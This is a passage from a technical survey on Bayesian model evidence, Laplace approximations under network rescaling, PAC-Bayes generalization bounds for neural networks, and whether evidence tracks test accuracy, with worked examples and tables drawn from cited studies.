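For the unknown mean measured in meters, with 100 observations and a prior standard deviation of 1 meter, switching to centimeters reduces H from 100 to 0.01 and log det H from 4.61 to −4.61. The prior variance rises from 1 to 10,000, so τ²H is still 100 and the penalty is still 2.308 nats. Leaving the prior variance at 1 would reduce the penalty to 0.005 nats but would also change the model, because the prior would then confine the mean to within a few centimeters of zero.

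For a Gaussian prior with any covariance C, the penalty is ½ log det(I + CH). A linear change of coordinates θ = Bφ turns CH into B⁻¹(CH)B, which has the same eigenvalues, so the penalty does not change. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) makes the determinant of the Hessian invariant in the same way, by multiplying H by the inverse of a metric. A metric is a matrix that defines distances between parameters and changes with the coordinates. The prior precision C⁻¹ can serve as that metric.

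If g is nonlinear, the evidence stays the same but its Laplace approximation changes, because the peak of the posterior density moves and a different Gaussian fits it. This is why changing from the bias to the log odds helped for the coin with ten heads. MacKay (1998) showed in *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation* that a similar change can improve the approximation for parameters that are probabilities.

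### Rescaled networks

The issue became prominent in deep learning through a debate about flat minima. Many researchers had observed that networks generalize better when the training loss rises slowly around the fitted weights. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that most definitions of flatness could not explain this. They used networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into a unit by a positive number α and all those out of it by 1/α leaves the network's function unchanged.

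The Hessian does change. Second derivatives with respect to the incoming weights shrink by a factor of α², and those with respect to the outgoing weights grow by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent version whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In a deep network, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Another measure of flatness, the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss, is infinite for every nontrivial minimum in these networks, so it rates them all as equally flat.

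They traced the confusion to Hinton and van Camp's description-length argument. The KL divergence in that argument does not depend on the coordinates, but the flatness measures that later authors derived from the argument do. The infinite volume also comes from leaving out the prior. Under a proper prior, which V(ε) uses, no region has a volume above 1.

Rescaling a network under a fixed prior moves it to another point with the same likelihood but a different prior density, so even the exact posterior density differs between the two points. A change of units, by contrast, relabels every point and transforms the prior with it.

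### The prior width chosen by Laplace evidence

People often train a network, then apply the Laplace approximation at the fitted weights and choose the prior precision with the highest approximate evidence. In *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, Pal and Rai (2026) prove that the chosen precision depends on which rescaled version of the network training happened to produce.

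Their example is a single unit with output c·ReLU(ax), where a, c and every x are positive. The output is then acx, the same product model as before. The Gauss–Newton matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, kq, where k is the sum of x² divided by the noise variance and q = a² + c². The chosen prior precision is

1/τ² = ½ [√(k²q² + 4k) − kq],

which is close to 1/q when the data are informative. This agrees with MacKay's condition, τ² = |w_MP|²/γ, because the effective number of parameters is close to 1. The table compares two versions of the same function for k = 100 and a fitted slope of 1.

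| Quantity | a = c = 1 | a = 10, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| q, the squared length of the weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| Nonzero eigenvalue | 200 | 10,001 |
| Effective number of parameters, τ² = 1 | 0.995 | 0.9999 |
| Log-determinant penalty, τ² = 1 (nats) | 2.65 | 4.61 |
| Distance penalty, τ² = 1 (nats) | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| Chosen prior variance | 2.0 | 100 |
| Total penalty at that variance (nats) | 3.50 | 7.41 |

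The chosen prior variance differs by a factor of 50 between the two versions. Even when each version uses its own best prior width, their log evidences differ by 3.9 nats. The exact evidence avoids this ambiguity because it integrates over all versions at once. For τ² = 1, its penalty is 4.07 nats, compared with 3.65 for the version with equal weights and 54.6 for the other.

Pal and Rai trained a network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and made 20 rescaled versions, drawing each hidden unit's log α at random with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen precision varied by a factor of 4.1 across versions, and the log evidence by about 35,000 nats. After averaging over the approximate posterior, the predicted probability of a class differed by as much as 0.26 for some test images, although the underlying networks gave identical outputs.

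### Balancing the weights first

To remedy this, they convert every version to a standard one before applying the Laplace approximation. The simplest standard gives each hidden unit incoming and outgoing weight vectors of equal length. Balancing one unit can unbalance units in adjacent layers, so the algorithm sweeps through the network repeatedly until the weights settle. Other standards fix the incoming length, the outgoing length or a compromise between them, and one can choose among these by comparing the evidence. Pal and Rai show that the procedure is equivalent to giving the original weights a prior that changes with the rescaling.

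On Fashion-MNIST, balancing reduced the spread in log evidence from about 35,000 nats to less than 0.02. It also improved the predicted probabilities of a CIFAR-10 image classifier without normalization layers. The average log loss on test images fell from 0.877 to 0.734, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.248 to 0.130, while accuracy stayed at about 77%.

Balancing did not produce this gain for larger networks on a harder version of the task with 100 classes, where Pal and Rai applied the Laplace approximation only to the last layer. Those networks were already close to balanced after training. For one of them, ResNet-50, the log loss was 0.76 as trained, 1.04 after random rescaling and 0.76 after balancing.

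Rescaling can also reverse a choice between models. Pal and Rai compared networks with 64 and 128 units per hidden layer on CIFAR-10, and the balanced evidence favored the smaller one by 12,400 nats. When they rescaled the smaller network strongly and the larger one slightly, the unbalanced evidence favored the larger one in all 400 comparisons. The ranking almost never changed when they rescaled both equally strongly, so a reversal requires quite different scales in the two networks.

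Balancing makes the approximation consistent but does not make it accurate. The approximation still uses one Gaussian for a posterior that extends along a curve of equivalent weights, and Pal and Rai say that balancing does not correct the singular behavior described by Watanabe's theory. Full balancing does not work for networks with normalization layers, which have different symmetries. Pal and Rai have no proof that the sweeps converge for the compromise standards other than equal lengths, although the procedure always converged within 200 sweeps.

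### Whether weight decay answers the objection

*Flatness After All?* replies that Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument fails for networks trained with weight decay. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the likelihood unchanged but changes the penalty on squared weights. The unit's contribution to the penalty becomes proportional to α² times the squared incoming length plus 1/α² times the squared outgoing length, which is smallest when the rescaled lengths are equal. At a minimum of the full objective the two lengths are therefore already equal, and rescaled versions of the network are not minima.

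This is a good answer when training reaches such a minimum. Pal and Rai's retraining results support it. Across separately trained Fashion-MNIST networks, the log of the chosen precision had a standard deviation of only 0.016, compared with 0.356 across rescaled versions of one network. The CIFAR-10 classifier is a counterexample. Balancing roughly halved its calibration error, so training had left its weights poorly suited to the Laplace approximation.

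The reply adds that as weight decay goes to zero, the soft rank, or effective number of parameters, approaches the rank of the Hessian, which rescaling cannot change. That protects the soft rank but not the log determinant. For large τ², the log-determinant penalty is approximately

(r/2) log τ² + ½ Σ log λᵢ,

where r is the rank and the sum covers the nonzero eigenvalues. The second term depends on the version however weak the weight decay is. In the single-unit example, the effective numbers of parameters differ by only 0.005 at τ² = 1, but the log-determinant penalties differ by 1.95 nats, and this difference does not disappear as τ² grows.

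Weight decay also depends on the choice of coordinates. Replacing c with 10c′ and applying the same decay to a and c′ would favor c = 10a instead of c = a. *Flatness After All?* accepts that coordinates matter, arguing that flatness has no meaning until one chooses how to measure distances between parameters. In Bayesian terms, that choice is part of the prior, so the penalty depends on both the fitted function and the prior.

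For a PAC-Bayes bound, the ambiguity between versions is harmless. With τ² = 1, the Gaussian posteriors from the single-unit example have KL divergences of 3.2 and 54.1 nats from the prior. The bound holds for every posterior at once, so an analyst can evaluate it for both and report the smaller result. Similarly, every version of the ELBO is a lower limit on the log evidence, so the analyst can report the highest, which is the closest. The Laplace evidence can be above or below the true value, so a higher figure is not necessarily better, and Pal and Rai need a convention to choose the version.

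## Numerical bounds for neural networks, from 2017

A modern network has far more weights than training examples, so even a small penalty per weight can make a PAC-Bayes bound vacuous. In 2001 Langford and Caruana computed useful bounds for networks with two hidden units. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first useful bounds for networks with hundreds of thousands or millions of weights.

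### A diagonal Gaussian around a trained network

Dziugaite and Roy used 55,000 MNIST images and merged the ten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. They trained each network by ordinary stochastic gradient descent and then placed a Gaussian around the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight and no correlations. They then adjusted the means and variances to lower the bound. At each step, they drew one set of weights from the Gaussian, measured a smooth substitute for the classification error, and took a gradient step to reduce the sum of this loss and the square-root penalty.

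The prior had the same variance τ² for every weight, and its mean was the network's random initial weights, which is allowed because they do not depend on the data. A union bound over a fixed grid of values accounted for the choice of τ². With a diagonal covariance, the log determinant in the KL divergence is a sum of terms ½ log(τ²/sᵢ), where sᵢ is the posterior variance of weight i. The optimizer increases each variance until the extra training errors outweigh the reduction in the KL divergence, so the method needs no Hessian.

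For the final figure, they used a tighter form of McAllester's theorem by Langford and Seeger:

kl(E_q[L̂] ‖ E_q[L]) ≤ [KL(q‖prior) + log(n/δ)] / (n − 1).

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between two coins whose probabilities of heads are the training error and the test error. The bound is the largest test error that satisfies the inequality. For the first network in the table, the KL divergence is 0.094 nats per example and the training error is 0.028. The square-root bound gives 0.245, but this form gives 0.161 because it accounts for the fact that rare errors vary less from sample to sample.

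| Network | Weights | KL divergence (nats) | Test error of random draws | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| Three hidden layers of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.503 | vacuous |

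With true labels, every bound is well below 0.5, the error rate of guessing, so the KL divergence can be small enough to guarantee that a real network does better than guessing. In the first network, the KL divergence averages only 0.011 nats per weight, so a typical weight keeps most of its prior width. The third network has five times as many weights, but its KL divergence is only two-thirds higher. A network can also memorize random labels, but its KL divergence is then 3.7 nats per example.

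Even so, the bounds are five to six times the measured error. They also apply to networks with randomly drawn weights, not to the original trained networks, which had test errors below 0.02. A standard bound computed from 10,000 test images is much tighter, at about 0.005 above the measured error.

Dziugaite and Roy suggest that symmetry accounts for some of the excess. Spreading the posterior over all 600! equivalent orderings of the hidden units could reduce the KL divergence by up to 3,240 nats if the prior treated the orderings alike. Most of this reduction is unavailable here because the prior is centered on one set of initial weights, which favors one ordering.

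### Aligning the Gaussian with the Hessian

A diagonal covariance can be narrow only along individual weights, but the sharp directions of the loss usually combine many weights. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) keeps independent variances but assigns them to approximate eigenvectors of the Hessian. The prior has the same variance in every direction, so rotating the axes does not change it.

The method approximates the Hessian of each layer separately, as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. One comes from the layer's inputs, and the other from the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The eigenvectors of the small matrices give those of the product, so the method doesn't need to store a matrix with one row per weight. It then runs Dziugaite and Roy's optimization along these eigenvectors, either keeping them fixed or updating them as the mean of the Gaussian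 moves.

| Network and task | Test error | Diagonal bound | Fixed eigenvectors | Updated eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 units, two classes | 0.015 | 0.154 | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| 600 units, ten classes | 0.018 | 0.287 | 0.242 | 0.213 |
| Two layers of 200 units, ten classes | 0.021 | 0.417 | 0.273 | 0.215 |

The best version closes about a quarter of the gap between the bound and the test error in the first row, and about half in the last. The optimized variances were smallest along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, as the formula for the best covariance predicts. The method still does not account for correlations between layers.

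*De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) uses the diagonal entries of the Hessian instead of its eigenvalues. It proves that its bound does not change when the network is rescaled, whereas a bound built from eigenvalues would. Both kinds of bound are valid, but choosing the diagonal for its invariance means giving up a posterior that can represent correlations between weights.

### The covariance, the Gaussian family and the prior

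Dziugaite and Roy changed several things at once, so their result does not show which mattered. Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, tested the changes separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 10, 5 and 2 classes. On MNIST, moving the prior mean from zero to the initial weights turned vacuous bounds into useful ones. Optimizing a separate variance for each weight then barely improved the bounds over those from a posterior with one shared variance.

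The choice of prior mean strongly affects the bound. Dziugaite and Roy drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of about 0.04 and started the optimization at a prior variance of 0.0025. With that variance and a prior mean of zero, a rough calculation gives a distance penalty of about 118,000 nats for the initial weights alone in the 471,000-weight network. A wider prior would reduce this penalty but increase the log determinant. Centering the prior on the initial weights removes their distance penalty, which does not depend on the data.

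Pitas then tested whether the optimizer had failed to find the best variances. Setting them by a diagonal version of the formula for A⁻¹ improved the MNIST bounds by 5–10%, so the optimizer had missed better variances. Choosing the prior variances from the same data improved the bounds by another 5–10%. A valid bound can't use a prior chosen this way, but the result shows how much a better diagonal prior could help. A covariance that included correlations among the weights into each neuron improved on even these invalid diagonal bounds by 4–8% at moderate to low training error. On CIFAR-10 every bound was vacuous.

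The remaining question is how much any Gaussian loses compared with the best possible posterior. Ujváry (2023), in *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations*, estimated this by drawing samples from the Gibbs posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that uses gradients to move through the weight space. Samples alone do not give the KL divergence, which also requires the evidence. Ujváry obtained it from the identity

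−log E_prior[exp(−nL̂)] = ∫₀¹ E_t[nL̂] dt,

where E_t averages over the distribution proportional to the prior times exp(−tnL̂). This means sampling at a series of values of t, from the prior at t = 0 to the full posterior at t = 1. The table compares the result with a diagonal Gaussian for a network of 15,742 weights that separates odd from even digits.

| Quantity | Diagonal Gaussian | Sampled Gibbs posterior |
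|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.096 | 0.040 |
| Test error | 0.093 | 0.042 |
| KL divergence per example (nats) | 0.0105 | 0.0195 |
| Bound | 0.164 | 0.108 |

Restricting the posterior to a diagonal Gaussian raises the bound by 5.6 percentage points here. The better posterior has nearly twice the KL divergence, but it fits the data much better, and its bound exceeds its test error by 0.067, almost the same as the diagonal Gaussian's 0.071. Both bounds include an allowance for estimating the training error from a few thousand samples. Without it, the bounds would be 0.145 for the diagonal Gaussian and 0.092 for the better posterior, so the allowance does not explain the difference.

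The sampled figures are estimates rather than guarantees because no one can fully verify that the samples represent the target distribution, as Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. Their most cautious calculation still gives 0.118. The true optimum may also be lower than the estimate. The diagonal Gaussian often had the better bound for the bounded log loss used in sampling, which should be impossible if the Gibbs posterior is optimal. Ujváry suspects that the KL divergence was overestimated. On the ten-digit task, the sampled bound is 0.176, while the thesis gives the diagonal bound as 0.207 in one table and 0.229 in another.

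The bound of 0.108 is still more than twice the test error. The sampling keeps the prior and the weight on the training loss fixed, so a better posterior cannot close much of this gap.

### A floor for covariances proportional to H⁻¹

Some accounts of flat minima make the posterior covariance proportional to H⁻¹, leaving out the prior. Balsubramani gets this form by summing the curvature over many training steps, until the sum outweighs the prior precision in every curved direction. The resulting bound has a large minimum penalty.

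Let the posterior covariance be cH⁻¹ and the prior covariance τ²I. Along eigenvector i, the ratio of posterior to prior variance is xᵢ = c/(τ²λᵢ). Leaving out the distance term, which is never negative, the KL divergence is

½ Σ (xᵢ − 1 − log xᵢ).

Each term is zero only if xᵢ = 1, so a direction has a cost whether the posterior is narrower or wider than the prior. The analyst can choose c/τ², which multiplies every xᵢ by the same factor. Setting the derivative with respect to its logarithm to zero gives Σxᵢ = d. The first two parts of the sum then cancel, and the remaining −½ Σ log xᵢ is

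(d/2) log(AM/GM),

where AM and GM are the arithmetic and geometric means of the inverse curvatures 1/λᵢ. No choice of prior width can bring the KL divergence below this floor, which is zero only if all the curvatures are equal.

Balsubramani applies it to a network with 1.47 million parameters and 50,000 training examples. The square-root bound can be below 1 only if the KL divergence is below about 100,000 nats, which requires AM/GM to be below 1.15. The tighter form in terms of coins hardly relaxes this condition, since even with zero training error it guarantees better than random guessing among ten classes only if the ratio is below 1.17. If the logarithms of the curvatures were Gaussian, a ratio of 1.15 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.5, or a factor of 1.7 in curvature.

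Real networks appear to be far from this. In trained Wide-ResNet image classifiers, the largest Hessian eigenvalues that Balsubramani measured ranged from 0.3 to 81. Every network also had negative eigenvalues, so a covariance proportional to H⁻¹ does not exist. Replacing H with the Gauss–Newton matrix removes the negative eigenvalues but leaves many zeros. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, the Gauss–Newton matrix has rank at most 450,000, so at least 69% of the directions would have infinite variance, which would make the KL divergence infinite.

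The problem comes from omitting the prior precision. The table compares the two covariances for the earlier three-direction example, with c = 1 and no distance penalty.

| τ²λ | Variance ratio, H⁻¹ | KL cost, H⁻¹ (nats) | Variance ratio, A⁻¹ | KL cost, A⁻¹ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 4.11 | 0.0001 | 4.11 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.0099 | 1.81 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 47.20 | 0.990 | 0.00002 |

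In the two sharp directions, the covariances are almost identical. In the flat direction, H⁻¹ makes the posterior's standard deviation ten times the prior's, which adds 47 nats to the KL divergence, while A⁻¹ = (H + I/τ²)⁻¹ leaves it at the prior width and adds almost nothing. Even with the best scale, the floor is 9.9 nats for H⁻¹ and 5.9 for A⁻¹. The floor therefore rules out the H⁻¹ posterior at network scale, but it does not apply to the log-determinant penalty ½ log det(I + τ²H), since flat directions contribute nothing to that penalty.

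### Counting curved directions instead of parameters

With covariance A⁻¹, a bound can depend on the number of curved directions and not on the number of parameters. This is easiest to prove for a model whose output is linear in its weights, with a single output and noise variance 1. The loss is the squared error, capped at 1 so that the theorem applies. Ujváry and colleagues use a linear version of the PAC-Bayes bound, which at one setting reads

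E_q[L] ≤ 2E_q[L̂] + (2/n)[KL(q‖prior) + log(2√n/δ)].

Let q be a Gaussian with any mean w̄ and covariance A⁻¹. As before, averaging over q adds γ, the effective number of parameters, to the total squared error, and the KL divergence is the distance penalty plus the log-determinant penalty minus γ/2. Capping the loss can only reduce the error. Since γ is at most Σ log(1 + τ²λᵢ), the average test loss is at most

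(2/n)[squared errors at w̄ + |w̄|²/2τ² + Σ log(1 + τ²λᵢ) + log(2√n/δ)].

Directions with zero curvature add nothing to the sum. If r eigenvalues are nonzero and the largest is λ_max, the sum is at most r log(1 + τ²λ_max), so extra parameters loosen the bound only if they add curvature or distance.

A limited rank is not enough by itself; the spectrum also has to fall off quickly. With more parameters than examples, r can equal n, and a typical term in the sum then has to be well below ½. If there are 50,000 examples and τ²λ = 10,000 for every nonzero eigenvalue, the sum alone makes the bound vacuous once r exceeds about 2,700. With ten outputs, the rank can reach 500,000, or 450,000 for the usual classification loss. If 1,000 directions had τ²λ = 10,000 and the other 449,000 had 0.01, the log-determinant penalty would be about 6,800 nats, or 0.14 per example. If all 450,000 had τ²λ = 100,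 it would exceed a million nats.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks are closer to the first case. *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* finds that a few diagonal entries of the Hessian are large and most are quite small. *Dissecting Hessian* describes a gap in the spectrum between the large eigenvalues, which are roughly as numerous as the classes, and the rest. In its experiments, the gap was absent after training on random labels, which fits the much higher KL divergence Dziugaite and Roy found for such labels. But neither observation determines the total contribution of several hundred thousand small eigenvalues.

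The linear derivation also assumes that the features multiplying the weights are fixed independently of the training data. The bound therefore does not apply to a network's linear approximation at its trained weights, because those features, and with them the prior over functions, depend on the training set. Linearizing at the random initial weights is valid, but the bound then covers the linearized model instead of the trained network.

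For the original nonlinear network, a Gaussian with covariance (G + I/τ²)⁻¹, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix at the trained weights, is still a valid posterior. Its KL divergence from a prior fixed in advance is exact, and flat directions still add nothing to it. But the training loss under this posterior no longer follows from G. In y = abx, a direction that is flat at one point is curved elsewhere, and a posterior that keeps the prior width in hundreds of thousands of directions reaches far from the trained weights. One therefore has to draw networks from the posterior and measure their errors. Dziugaite and Roy found that these errors can stay low after optimizing the posterior, with a training error of about 0.03 for networks in which most weights kept their prior width.

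Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, use rank in a different sense. They write each m × n weight matrix as a product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix, and place the prior and the posterior on the two factors. The complexity term in their bound then grows like √(r(m + n)) instead of √(mn). For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with r = 10, the term falls from 1,000 to 141, before constants. This reduction comes from having fewer parameters and does not depend on the curvature of the loss. The factorization can raise the training error if the best weight matrix is not close to low rank.

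### Priors fitted to part of the data

The largest improvements have come from changing the prior. A common method splits the training set in two, trains a network on the first part, and centers the prior on the result. The posterior may use all the data, but the bound counts training errors only on the second part, which the prior has not seen. Ujváry lists the best bounds on classification error known in 2023, all from work by Lotfi and colleagues on compressed networks:

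| Data set | Prior independent of the data | Prior fitted to data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Balsubramani's formula for Gaussian posteriors shows how such an improvement can arise. If the prior covariance is also proportional to H⁻¹, all the variance ratios are equal and the floor vanishes. If the prior mean equals the trained weights, the distance term vanishes too. A prior fitted to half the data can approach both conditions, because the two halves usually have similar curvature and lead to similar predictions.

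In the example of the unknown mean, the log-determinant penalty for 100 observations is the penalty for the first 50 plus a further penalty for the last 50, computed using the posterior after the first 50 as the prior.

| Prior standard deviation | All 100 observations (nats) | First 50 | Last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.26 | 0.35 |

A bound with a fitted prior includes only the last column, so it omits the reduction in volume from the first 50 observations, which is most of the total. The width of the original prior also has little effect on this bound, unlike on the full evidence, so a vague prior adds almost nothing to the penalty. In terms of evidence, the penalty is the one in P(second half | first half), which measures how well the model predicts the second half of the data after learning from the first.

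Splitting the data can loosen the bound. In this example, with a prior standard deviation of 10, the KL divergence falls from 4.11 to about 0.35 nats on average, but only 50 observations remain for the bound. The gap in the square-root bound rises from 0.243 to 0.272, because the term log(n/δ) was already larger than the KL divergence. For a network with a KL divergence of thousands of nats, the reduction in KL divergence usually outweighs the loss of observations.

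Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, avoid splitting the data by training the prior and posterior together on all of it, with a bound that accounts for the prior's adjustable parameters. They also use the ordinary, unbounded log loss. Two earlier bounds for such losses gave values above 5 for a CIFAR-10 network, whereas the test loss before any training was 2.30. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues aim more for accuracy than for a tight certificate, and their networks roughly matched the test accuracy of conventionally trained ones with carefully tuned regularization.

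In the limiting case of a data split, the analyst trains the prior on the first part of the data and uses it unchanged as the posterior. The KL divergence is then zero, and the bound becomes an ordinary guarantee from held-out examples, which can be tight for any network that predicts well, whether its minimum is flat or sharp. Ujváry, citing Lotfi and colleagues, argues that bounds with data-independent priors explain generalization better, even though they are much looser.

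## Does a smaller penalty go with better predictions?

A bound can be valid for two networks without showing which predicts better. In MacKay's curve-fitting tests, higher evidence mostly went with lower test error, but those models had at most a few dozen well-determined parameters. Since 2021, several groups have tested whether the log-determinant penalty also helps choose between modern networks.

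### Choosing networks and weights by Laplace evidence

Immer, Bauer and colleagues apply MacKay's method to much larger networks in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021). They calculate the Laplace evidence from an approximate Gauss–Newton matrix and use it to choose architectures and settings such as weight decay strength. The method needs no validation data and can adjust some settings during training. They report that it outperforms cross-validation, and they advise choosing whichever trained network has the higher log evidence.

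Dhahri and colleagues prune networks trained to increase this evidence. They score each weight by its squared value times its posterior precision. If the precision matrix is diagonal, setting a weight to zero lowers the quadratic approximation to the log posterior by half this score, so weights with the lowest scores should be safest to remove. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 after pruning.

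| Rule for removing weights | 95% removed, ordinary training | 95% removed, evidence training | 99% removed, ordinary training | 99% removed, evidence training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision times squared weight | 37.5% | 90.0% | 17.3% | 66.3% |
| Size of the weight | 32.9% | 81.8% | 16.1% | 41.8% |
| Effect on gradients (GraSP) | 26.5% | 82.2% | 15.8% | 41.5% |
| Random | 10.5% | 10.0% | 10.3% | 9.8% |

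Evidence training helps under all three informed rules, so the gain does not come from the scoring rule alone. With 80% of the weights removed by size, the advantage is much smaller, 91.6% against 88.2%. These results show that the evidence is useful for identifying weights a network does not need, but not that a network with higher evidence predicts better than one with lower evidence.

### A diffuse prior

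*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that a smaller penalty need not go with better predictions. The evidence is the probability of the training data under the prior, whereas someone choosing a trained network wants to know how well the posterior predicts new data. A very wide prior can greatly lower the evidence while hardly affecting those predictions.

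Their simplest example, also the running example here, is a Gaussian with an unknown mean. The table uses 100 observations with an average of 0.3 and gives each log evidence relative to the null model. The last column covers only the second 50 observations, scored after learning from the first 50, and assumes both halves average 0.3.

| Prior standard deviation | Fitted mean | Log evidence, all 100 (nats) | Log evidence, last 50 given first 50 (nats) |
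|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2970 | 2.15 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 0.3000 | −0.11 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 0.3000 | −2.41 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.3000 | −4.71 | 1.90 |

The evidence falls by a factor of about 950 from the first row to the last. But the expected loss on a new observation changes by less than 0.0003 nats if the true mean is within one standard error of the observed average.

The log evidence is the sum of the log scores for forecasting each observation from the earlier ones. It is 4.60 nats lower with a prior standard deviation of 1,000 than with one of 10, and nearly all of that difference comes from the first observation. After that observation, the mean is known to within about one unit under either prior, so the two models make almost the same forecasts.

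The evidence can also favor the worse predictor. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the odds for the free mean are 6.7, about seven times the odds with a standard deviation of 10. But the narrow prior pulls the fitted mean halfway to zero, to 0.15. The wide prior therefore predicts better if the true mean is above about 0.225, which the data suggest but do not establish. Otherwise the narrow prior predicts better.

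In a larger example, Lotfi and colleagues simulated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, whose coefficients tended to shrink as the frequency rose. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the lowest three, giving every coefficient a prior standard deviation of 1. The log evidence was 28.9 for the larger model and 53.8 for the smaller one, although only the larger model could represent the true function, and it predicted better after about 50 points. The smaller model had the higher evidence until there were about 297 points.

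The prior caused this failure. With a prior that shrank with frequency, as the true coefficients did, the larger model predicted well from both small and large samples. This fits MacKay's advice to treat a conflict between evidence and test error as a reason to revise the model.

Lotfi and colleagues warn that following this advice too freely leads to overfitting. They fitted a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth functions, with a small neural network as its mean function. Training that network to maximize the evidence produced a curve that followed the training points too closely and gave overconfident predictions elsewhere. The log determinant could not prevent this because it does not depend on the prior mean. The same thing happens in the running example if the analyst moves the center of the prior to 0.3 and shrinks its width toward zero. Both penalties vanish, and the odds rise to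 90, the full gain in likelihood.

### Missing peaks

The argument about diffuse priors applies even to the exact evidence. Lotfi and colleagues separately object to the Laplace approximation because it measures the volume under only one peak. In their example, observations have mean sin(w) and variance 1, and w has a uniform prior between −α and α. Because the sine function repeats, widening the prior adds peaks in proportion to its width. The exact evidence therefore stays roughly constant once the prior covers a full period, while the Laplace estimate falls in proportion to 1/α.

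For α = 10π, the prior covers ten periods. If the average of the observations is between −1 and 1, there are two peaks per period, so a single sharp peak contains about a twentieth of the volume. The Laplace estimate is then about 3.0 nats too low. Using it to choose α would give too narrow a prior, even though the exact evidence is no higher for a narrower one.

Having several peaks can also improve predictions, because networks at different peaks often make different mistakes and averaging their outputs can be more accurate than using any one network. The log evidence does not include this benefit, because it equals the average log likelihood of single draws from the posterior minus the KL divergence. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that even the exact evidence is a poor guide to the accuracy of averaged predictions.

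### Twenty-five image classifiers

A test of the approach of Immer and colleagues used 25 convolutional and residual networks of different depths and widths, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It compared the networks' ranking by Laplace evidence, calculated at several fixed prior precisions, with their test accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate when the prior precision was 100, but less accurate when it was 0.1 or 0.001. The negative correlation was stronger at 0.001. The prior precision hardly changed the accuracies.

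The log determinant may explain this. Lowering the precision from 100 to 0.001 multiplies τ² by 100,000, which adds ½ log 100,000 = 5.76 nats to the penalty for each direction that was already sharp. If one network has 10,000 more such directions than another, its penalty grows by 57,600 nats more. With a wide enough prior, the ranking can depend mostly on the number of sharp directions. Larger networks usually have more of them and are often more accurate.

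This experiment cannot separate the two objections, because a diffuse prior lowers the exact evidence and missing peaks lower the Laplace estimate further. It also fixes the prior precision, which Immer and colleagues adjust during training. When Lotfi and colleagues adjusted it too, the evidence correlated positively with accuracy across the 25 networks. For the convolutional networks alone, the correlation was still negative with a single fitted precision. Fitting a separate precision for each layer raised the overall correlation, as MacKay had also found, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that there is no general rule for how many precisions to fit.

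The result is consistent with the bound by Germain and colleagues, which falls as the evidence rises. A model with very low evidence has a loose bound, and a loose bound is compatible with either good or bad predictions. In practice, the tightest bounds for deep networks come from pruning the weights and rounding them coarsely, which makes predictions worse. Adding parameters usually improves predictions but loosens the bounds.

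### Conditional evidence

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues drop the early forecasts. Their conditional log evidence is

log P(tₘ, …, tₙ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁, M),

the log probability of the later data after learning from the earlier data. The last column of the table for the unknown mean is an example, and it barely depends on the width of the prior. The same quantity appears in PAC-Bayes bounds whose prior comes from part of the data.

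Conditional evidence is also easier to estimate. Random draws from a network's prior almost never fit the data, so averaging their likelihoods gives a useless estimate of the full evidence. Draws from the posterior given the first part of the data fit the rest much better, and averaging their likelihoods doesn't require computing a determinant.

For the 25 image classifiers, conditional evidence correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low prior precisions. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions. They were accurate but overconfident, and a few confident mistakes greatly lower the probability the model assigns to the held-out labels. Correcting their confidence improved the correlation. In a comparison of six architectures on CIFAR-10, the full evidence correlated positively with test log likelihood for small training sets and negatively for larger ones, while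 conditional evidence correlated positively at every size.

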